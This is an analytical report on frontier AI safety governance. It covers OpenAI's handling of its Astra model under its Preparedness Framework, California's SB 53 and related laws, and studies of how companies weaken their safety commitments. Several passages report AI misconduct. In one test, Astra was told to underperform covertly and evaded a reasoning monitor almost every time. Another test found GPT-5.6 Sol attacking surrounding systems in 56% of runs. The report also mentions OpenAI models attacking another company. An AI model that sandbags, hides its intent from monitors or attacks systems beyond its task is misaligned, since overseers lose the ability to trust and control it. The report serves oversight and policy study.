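| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks after the July incident |
| Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Paused it until it met them, with "a significant number" of workloads still waiting on 18 August |
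| Astra training and tests that met the controls | Continued |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Held it until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still held them on 1 September |

In the September post, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking functions, and OpenAI planned to extend access to vetted defenders.

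### Whether Astra was Critical

The best evidence that Astra had reached the threshold came from tests on widely used software, in which OpenAI's experts could supervise the model but not give it ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, the kind of access Johnston had thought the threshold might require.

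Other results, however, suggested limits to Astra's abilities. Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI also suspected that Astra's perfect score on a public test of exploit-writing was inflated, because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data.

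OpenAI declared the threshold met, although it could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems and cited Irregular's results in support. This was a strict reading of its rules, as was its decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure that it qualified.

However, declaring Astra Critical in September had less serious consequences for OpenAI than it would have had in early August. By then, OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough, and it announced both conclusions in the same post. It never said that it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, which is the one situation in which the clause unambiguously requires a halt.

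### Did development halt?

OpenAI continued some Astra training throughout August because it allowed work that met the new security controls, even if that work would make the model more capable.

It is also unclear how much of the delay the clause caused. OpenAI began the two-week pause in response to the July incident, to secure its training systems, and the pause may have ended before the company raised the alarm about Astra. The largest run OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, not the version it released in September. The only stoppage OpenAI tied directly to the 7 August finding was the pause on Astra work that did not meet the new controls.

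OpenAI could defend a partial halt in three ways. First, the clause applies to a model that has reached the Critical threshold, and in August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have done so. For models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the threshold, the framework calls for extra safeguards and "extreme caution" rather than a halt.

Second, a total halt would be self-defeating, because OpenAI makes a model safer partly by training it to refuse dangerous requests, which is a form of development. OpenAI exempted safety work for this reason in 2023, and a sensible reader would assume the same exemption in version 2. This defence covers only part of what OpenAI did. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its secure systems first, but it did not limit the continuing work to safety and alignment.

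The third defence rests on the word "specified". OpenAI must halt until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this lets the company resume once it has written the standards down, which makes the halt little more than a requirement to write a document. If the list of controls it published on 7 August counts, the halt ended on the day it began. Other passages in the framework require working safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI still could not train one with safeguards that existed only on paper.

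OpenAI did more than this literal reading demands, but less than most people would understand by "halt". It could have been stricter and stopped all training meant to make Astra more capable until the safeguards were ready. The evidence does not show a breach, because OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical and so much of the clause is open to interpretation.

### Where was the Critical standard?

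The framework's appendix lists possible safeguards for High models and ways to test each one, but it has no such list for Critical models. When OpenAI wrote version 2, it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

The public learned about the standard in instalments:

- On 7 August OpenAI listed types of control, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights.
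- On 18 August it added examples and some procedures. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, for instance, they are expected to pause the activity.
- On 1 September it named the two dangers that safeguards for a model like Astra must address, which are people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised.
- On 3 September it published a summary of its internal Safeguards Report.

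Outsiders therefore knew about some of the security measures before OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. But OpenAI published the nearest thing to a general statement of what a Critical model requires in the same post that declared Astra had met it. None of these publications gave a result that would have led OpenAI to judge the safeguards inadequate.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders contributed evidence but had no say in the decision. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether humans could still monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about how well monitoring worked overall. OpenAI was still running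 a new round of jailbreak tests when it declared the safeguards sufficient.

A standard published in advance might have made the most difference in monitoring. OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. In one test, OpenAI told models to underperform deliberately and hide it. A monitor given only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

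If OpenAI had written in 2025 that such a monitor must catch at least 90% of these attempts by a Critical model, it would have had to delay Astra, find another safeguard or publicly lower the figure. OpenAI had reasons to go ahead. Astra had hidden its intentions because testers told it to, monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in some other tests, and Astra broke fewer safety rules than its predecessor. These may be good reasons, but OpenAI weighed them after seeing the results. It now says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it does not specify the limit.

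OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep parts of the Safeguards Report secret, since details of its defences could help attackers. But it could publish the pass marks without explaining how the defences work. The clause does not specify who must write the standard or where it must appear, and OpenAI chose the option that gave outsiders the least to check. The finding on this point is "easier path taken".

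### A real delay under an unpublished standard

OpenAI's best defence is that the rule worked. The company tested its own model, found a possible danger and disclosed it within a day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI reported that the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs.

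There are signs that the time was useful. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the July incident, that gives a model a very hard task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of how this test related to Astra's training, and cautioned that a lack of failures in its tests did not prove the model was reliable elsewhere.

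These results also bring OpenAI closer to meeting a condition it set in 2023. Its first framework required "dependable evidence" that a model with critical abilities would not start dangerous tasks unless someone told it to. Version 2 has no such general condition and lets OpenAI choose among several kinds of safeguard against a misaligned model. After July, however, the company began requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, a stricter practice than the framework's text requires.

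The case against OpenAI is that it wrote most of the standard, applied it to its own product and declared it met, all within 25 days of the first warning. The speed does not prove carelessness, because the company had been strengthening its defences against hacking since February and had begun to secure its training systems in July. The greater problem is that nobody outside the company could have overruled it. If a safeguard had fallen short, OpenAI could have lowered the requirement before anyone knew what it was, and the public record would look much the same.

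OpenAI did not give Astra's original release date in any of these announcements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was two weeks or two months late. They also cannot tell how much OpenAI would have done after the July incident even without a Critical clause, since a company whose models have just attacked another business has strong reasons to improve its security.

The clause probably affected OpenAI's conduct. It gave the company a threshold to test against and a reason to announce the result before OpenAI had a solution. The clause had much less influence over when work could resume, because that depended on a standard OpenAI was still writing.

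### The promised rewrite and the preparedness team

In its 18 August post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment, and to reflect the abilities of future models, but gave no date. Constantin described the plan as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December. When it added two smaller models to Astra's system card on 22 September, it still quoted version 2's definition of High. In November it described its current safeguards in a post, not in a new version of the framework.

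The August promise had no deadline, so it is not overdue. But version 2 said OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. Although "expect" is weaker than "will", readers could reasonably have relied on this statement, since it was the only indication of where the missing standard would appear. OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026, four months before the warning about Astra. The finding is "commitment postponed".

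OpenAI's arrangements for applying the framework were also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

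The disagreement is therefore partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI gave the preparedness team specific duties, including a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. In version 2, it assigned the main duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board, so splitting up the team would not breach the current text. Doing so could still weaken the framework in practice if nobody below the leadership had a full view of the risks. The public evidence does not show whether that happened, or whether it affected the decision on Astra.

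OpenAI still has time to set a standard for biology in advance. It has published warning levels for four tests of Critical biological ability, using a survey of 14 outside experts to help set some of them, and Astra scored below all four. The company has also discussed safeguards for the Critical level with scientists and biosecurity specialists. If it publishes the safeguards it will require, and the results they must achieve, before a model reaches those warning levels, outsiders will be able to compare its next decision with requirements it set beforehand.

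## Laws that rely on company frameworks, and separate compliance documents

When OpenAI declared its safeguards for Astra sufficient, nobody outside the company could overrule it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that partly address this problem by requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A state can therefore sue a company that breaks its own rules. But the company still writes those rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a compliance document for the law to apply to, separate from their voluntary frameworks.

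### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full only to a "large frontier developer", which is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA's online archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

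The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, security and the risks of using models internally. The law does not set a threshold, specify which safeguards are enough or require outside testing. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it from the final text.

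Other provisions do constrain the company:

- It breaks the law if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, or about how it manages catastrophic risk in general. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
- It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
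- It must publish a report on each new frontier model, with summaries of its risk assessments, no later than the day it deploys the model.
- It can owe up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's Attorney General can sue.

SB 53's deadline for model reports would have settled some of the arguments of 2025. The law says a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to outsiders, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have struggled to claim that exception for an "experimental" model it had given to all its free users. The law also defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so a company can't exclude a model because it has a better one. SpaceXAI dated its card for Grok 4.5 five days after the model's release in July 2026. If the model was above the computing threshold and SpaceXAI had published no other report, the company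 missed a legal deadline.

SB 53's rule on amendments is weaker than some companies' own practice. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. In May 2025 it narrowed its promise to guard against theft by insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If SB 53 had applied to that policy, Anthropic could have published the change and its reasons as late as 22 days after the release.

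The fine is also small, since the smallest company that the law covers in full earns $1 million in about 18 hours. A company may have more to fear from a judge deciding what its framework means. The good-faith exemption covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own rules could still owe a penalty. A judge can rule on this only if the Attorney General sues.

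The law does not cover some risky models because they fall below its computing threshold. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold. DeepSeek's latest models did not, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The bill was meant to carry out an expert report's recommendations, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". The report cited the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can distort what the public believes even when evidence is available.

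### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act repeats much of SB 53, but its wording is firmer in places. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, so a vague account of the company's "approach" is harder to defend. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. California lets a company set its own "reasonable schedule" for sending the state summaries of its internal risks, whereas in New York a state office has to agree to the schedule.

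That office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also make rules, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the office used this power to explain what "in detail" requires, a regulator would be interpreting part of the law before any dispute reached a court. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that from 2028 the largest developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires. An early version of New York's bill included an audit requirement, but legislators dropped it after strong opposition.

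The Illinois auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The centre defends this as a modest but real step because experts still disagree about safety benchmarks.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter describe it on artificialintelligenceact.eu as one way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its requirements go further than those of the American laws. For example, signatories must assess the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also states that appropriate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art", unless a signatory can conclusively rule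 out the risk with a less advanced method.

Yet the Code leaves the central decision, whether a model's risk is acceptable, to the company. Under Commitment 4, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories set their own criteria, determine whether a model meets them and decide whether to proceed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes sample danger levels and safeguards but notes that these "are not prescribed by the Code of Practice". The Code's approach is close to NIST's position on risk tolerance, except that signatories must set at least one danger level beyond what their models can already do.

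### Why a company might write less

Suppose three companies each plan to test their models every three months. The first puts that interval in the framework it publishes under SB 53. If it finishes a round three days late, as Anthropic once did, it could be fined up to $1 million. The second promises to test "at appropriate intervals", so it has no fixed deadline to miss. The third uses the same vague phrase in its legal framework and promises three-month intervals in a separate voluntary policy. It gets credit for the stricter promise but can't be fined under its legal framework for missing the interval.

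A law that penalises companies for breaking their commitments therefore gives them a reason to make fewer, or to put them in a document the law doesn't cover. But companies may also have legitimate reasons to keep two documents. A company may want to test a demanding rule before it knows whether the rule works, and if every sentence could lead to a fine, its lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious ones.

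The NYU centre is more worried about vague wording than about the number of documents. It complains that several developers make commitments that an auditor cannot meaningfully check, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can establish whether a company consulted experts, but a company that said only that it "may" do so has complied either way.

SB 53 still applies to the third company's voluntary policy in one respect, because it bans misleading public statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If the company told the public that it tested every three months but secretly tested once a year, the Attorney General could argue that it had misled the public. The ban would not help much in a dispute over an ambiguous sentence, because the company could reply that its reading was reasonable and in good faith.

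### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) on 28 May 2026. The document says that, for the purposes of the California law, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". It is also the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU Code.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the earlier dispute, in February, almost four months before it published the new document. SB 53 was already in force and required a published framework. Unless OpenAI had published another compliance document, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for the one the law required. This strengthens the Midas Project's claim that the law applied to the disputed sentence, although it does not settle what the sentence meant.

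In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new compliance document applies the "relevant parts" of the framework to specific legal duties. OpenAI also says that the framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws and does not depend on their computing thresholds.

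| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Most dangerous level of hacking ability | Critical | Tier 3, in almost the same words |
| Safeguards for each level | Listed for High; a Critical standard still to come | None listed |
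| Development of a model at the top level | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No halt clause |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, under conditions | No such clause |
| Long-range autonomy | A research category with no threshold | Part of three tiers for loss of control, mostly "exploratory" |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, but without tiers |

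The most demanding promise, to halt development, appears only in the voluntary text. Under the legal document, OpenAI will not deploy a model with unacceptable risk unless it adds enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". That implies OpenAI would not approve further work on a model with unacceptable risk, but it is not a promise to stop.

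The legal document also does little to cover models before their release. OpenAI applies its processes to models it has deployed externally and, for the risk of a model getting around human oversight, "in some cases" to models it has deployed internally. Astra was still unreleased in August 2026, so most of the argument about whether OpenAI had halted Astra's development concerned a promise outside the legal document. The legal document also omits the requirement for misalignment safeguards that was at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so the Attorney General would have less to enforce if the same dispute arose now.

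The legal document is stricter in other respects. It counts a much smaller disaster as catastrophic. This has had little visible effect on the thresholds, since OpenAI describes the upper tiers for hacking and biology in nearly the same terms as High and Critical. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes, and the reasons for them, in a change log within 30 days.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but seems to cover it again because of the EU Code. The legal document covers "harmful manipulation", including interference in elections, but sets no level at which a model would be too manipulative to release. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend heavily on how people use a model, but it lets OpenAI release a model before it has any evidence of the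 harm.

The tiers for loss of control are new as well. A model reaches Tier 2 if it works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Astra may be close to Tier 2, because a monitor of its reasoning rarely caught it underperforming on purpose. But the document doesn't specify any particular safeguard for Tier 2, so declaring that Astra had reached it would not automatically oblige OpenAI to do anything.

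OpenAI's reasons for wanting two documents do not explain why the one with legal force leaves out the halt clause and the lists of safeguards. The finding is "easier path taken", because SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to copy them into it, or to name the Preparedness Framework itself as its legal framework.

OpenAI may not have separated the documents completely. The legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. A prosecutor could argue that this makes the appendix part of the legal framework, while OpenAI could answer that it cited the appendix only as background reading.

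### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic made the same division earlier. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said would "serve as our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy", reflecting what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

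The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It has its own tiers for judging a model's abilities and also covers safeguards, the protection of model weights and incident response.

GovAI points out that the February 2026 rewrite of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explanation. Anthropic had announced that its compliance framework covered all of these, so a reader who looked only at the better-known voluntary policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had stopped managing them.

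However, Anthropic made its newest promises in the voluntary policy, two months after it published the compliance framework. These include Risk Reports, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the situations in which it must delay a model because of what competitors are doing. SB 53 makes Anthropic follow these promises only if it also puts them in its compliance framework.

GovAI notes that the Risk Reports broadly match the information that SB 53 requires companies to send the state every quarter. But the state keeps those summaries confidential, and California's public records law exempts them. Anthropic's voluntary promise is therefore valuable mainly because it gives the public a version of information that only the state would otherwise see.

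SB 53 makes it harder for a company to hide that it has dropped a safety commitment, but does not stop the company from dropping it. In its December announcement, Anthropic argued that the law would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later, it publicly abandoned its promise to pause. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, SB 53 would only have required Anthropic to publish a justification within 30 days, and it gave one the same day.

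### NIST and ISO standards in the legal documents

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to mention outside standards, because one of the ten subjects is how a developer builds national and international standards into its framework. OpenAI writes that its approach is "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, but it does not list the NIST outcomes it has chosen or claim an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In the same document, OpenAI is much more specific about information security, citing ISO 27001 certification and other audits.

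SB 53 appears to allow the wording "informed by", which is the least demanding way to address the subject. Obtaining a certificate would be more demanding, but it would give an auditor something to examine.

Laws that reward a company for following one of these standards raise a similar difficulty. A court would have to decide how many of NIST's outcomes a company must pursue to count as following the framework, or whether an ISO certificate covered the system that caused the harm. A legislature could settle both questions by naming the outcomes a company must achieve and requiring the certificate to cover the system in question.

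### Proposals for outside judges

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for potentially serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development.

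The request followed the attack on Hugging Face, which had not triggered the law. Under SB 53, an incident is reportable only if it involves death, injury, an actual catastrophe or a model deceiving its own developer. OpenAI's proposal would fill that gap. It would also put one definition of a serious incident in the law, so courts rather than the company would interpret it. But it would not give anyone new power over the rest of a company's framework, such as the power to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether a safeguard is good enough.

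The proposal could also help OpenAI commercially. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, says the extra costs could create a "moat" against smaller developers. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned California's governor that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. For now, the $500 million revenue threshold exempts small companies from most of SB 53, so this objection depends on whether the state later extends the rules to them. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

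A proposed industry standards body would affect interpretation more directly. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the industry.

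A body with similar powers could give all developers the same definition of a threshold and decide whether a model had crossed it. A body that only ran tests would leave the company to interpret the results. The developers would also have to avoid controlling the body, since they would presumably pay for it and supply much of its expertise.

Other proposals would bring outsiders into the companies. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require developers to give evaluators access to their development work. Amodei wanted such evaluators to have "employee-like access" so they could verify whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test one another's models.

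These arrangements would matter most in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have seen the ambiguous requirement and asked about it before release. An auditor under the Illinois law might find the problem months later, and only if the requirement was in the framework being audited. Neither could necessarily make OpenAI adopt the stricter reading.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point to Rubio-Licht, arguing that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Bogen wanted agreed ways of measuring risk, a clear division of responsibilities and a duty to fix whatever the testers find. Without these, outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise".

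That June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would make developers answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results" of their tests. How much an agency can do depends on the details of the law. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed another proposal that would require a federal body to evaluate models before release. It found that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. The proposal also used the term "severe risk" without defining it, which would leave companies and the government to argue over its meaning.

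## How common lenient readings are

Nobody knows how often companies interpret their safety policies leniently. The disputes described so far are public because a company disclosed something or a critic noticed it, so they may not be typical. Wider studies show that companies leave many important decisions open, and that when they change existing commitments they usually loosen them. There is much less evidence on how companies interpret their existing rules, and some of it shows them being stricter than they had to be.

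### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Critics can only accuse a company of misreading a promise if the promise is public and precise enough to misread. Anthropic and OpenAI feature in so many disputes partly because they publish detailed policies and report some of their own failures. For example, outsiders learned from Anthropic itself that it once finished its tests three days late.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, contains an example of how disclosure attracts criticism. Only OpenAI revealed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, admitting that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". The index then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. Companies that revealed nothing received no such advice, although some may have tested just as late.

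Suppose two companies each make 50 judgement calls a year, ten of them lenient. Critics spot eight of the lenient calls at the company that publishes its reasoning every time, and none at the company that publishes nothing. The first company looks far worse, although both were equally lenient.

The record is also biased in the companies' favour. Companies have a strong incentive to announce their cautious decisions, and they usually write the only detailed account of them. To calculate how often companies are lenient, researchers would need a list of all their judgement calls, including routine ones, and no company appears to publish one.

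### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying every company's policy instead of waiting for disputes. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

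A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it covered the subject moderately well, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Two researchers scored the policies initially, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Saying that the company "will" do something scored higher than saying that it "may consider" doing it, so the scores partly measure how much discretion each company kept.

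Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already written. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

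The gap between typical and best practice varies by subject. In governance, which includes risk committees and audits, the median score was 20% and the best available practice would score 75%. In risk analysis, the figures were 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods of governance exist but few companies adopt them, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, the usual defence of flexible wording applies much better to thresholds than to governance, because a company may not know how to measure "meaningful" help with a weapon but can appoint an auditor.

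Promises to pause were weak even in the best policies. Only four companies reached 50% on this criterion, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Each of the four had left itself some room:

- OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause training, but used weaker language about models it had released. (The researchers scored version 2.2 of its policy, before the company dropped its general promise to pause.)
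- Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Companies also put off describing the safeguards for their most dangerous levels. OpenAI has no standard for its Critical level, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, set out safeguards for only the first three of its four levels. No company gave a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

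### What a score for wording leaves out

A company can earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no model will reach it. A company with a careful safety programme can also score badly because it has published little about it. SaferAI, which produced an earlier version of the ratings, also helped G42 write its policy, which came third. The researchers disclosed this, but people who know the criteria can write a policy that meets them.

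A high score does not mean a company has behaved well, and may expose it to more accusations. Anthropic has promised more than any other company in the study, so its critics have more to check, while Cohere has promised so little that its policy would be hard to break.

The study includes one worrying comparison between wording and conduct. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final version of the framework without them. The draft did not cover Grok 4, so the release did not breach it. The study records the August change as "threshold redefined". xAI may have had a good reason for the change, but did not publish one.

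### How companies change their promises

Other companies' revisions show a similar tendency. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared twelve pairs of consecutive policy versions from seven developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Of the 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a different or non-binding text. The share stays above two-thirds when any one company is excluded.

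Such an edit can involve only a few words. Google DeepMind had described a dangerous level of AI research ability as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It replaced the words after "accelerating" with "from historical rates", which removed both the 2x example and the 2020–2024 baseline. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments that companies added to their policies. If every addition counted as an improvement, weakenings would make up just under half of all changes. That share is less alarming, but a new promise to publish reports doesn't replace an earlier one to stop. Some weakenings are sensible, and Anthropic's longer interval between tests may have been one of them.

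Zhu mainly wanted to know whether readers could learn about the changes from the company's own account of its revision. For 30% of changes, the company did not mention the subject in its account. For another 34%, it mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Companies did not clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

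Anthropic deserves praise for rewriting its policy openly in February 2026 and explaining at length why it was dropping the promise to pause. But its account did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 significant changes that Zhu found in that version, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Readers could discover these changes only by comparing the old and new versions.

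The study has some weaknesses. Versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies it examined, did much of the classification, and the author settled the disputed cases. No other person classified the changes independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample, their answers often differed from the author's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, but they also classified most changes as weakenings.

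Zhu does not claim that companies hid anything on purpose, since the people who write change logs may be more eager to describe new projects. The study also covers only text, so it does not show whether a company later took advantage of the looser wording.

### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring conduct. It divides the eight commitments in the 2023 White House pledge into 30 yes-or-no tests and applies them to all 16 companies that signed. A company passed a test only if the researchers found public evidence that it had done what it promised.

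The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. Apple, which signed about a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Results varied widely by type of promise.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
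| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% |
| Help to solve society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two different averages for protecting model weights, one in its summary and the other in its results. Both make this the promise with the weakest evidence, and the summary reports that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The top score is slightly inflated because several companies passed the tests on marking audio and images without making any. The eight companies that made them averaged 84%.

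A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it would score zero. It has a fair reason for silence, since details could help a thief. However, at least one company passed each of the three tests on this subject, so some disclosure is possible.

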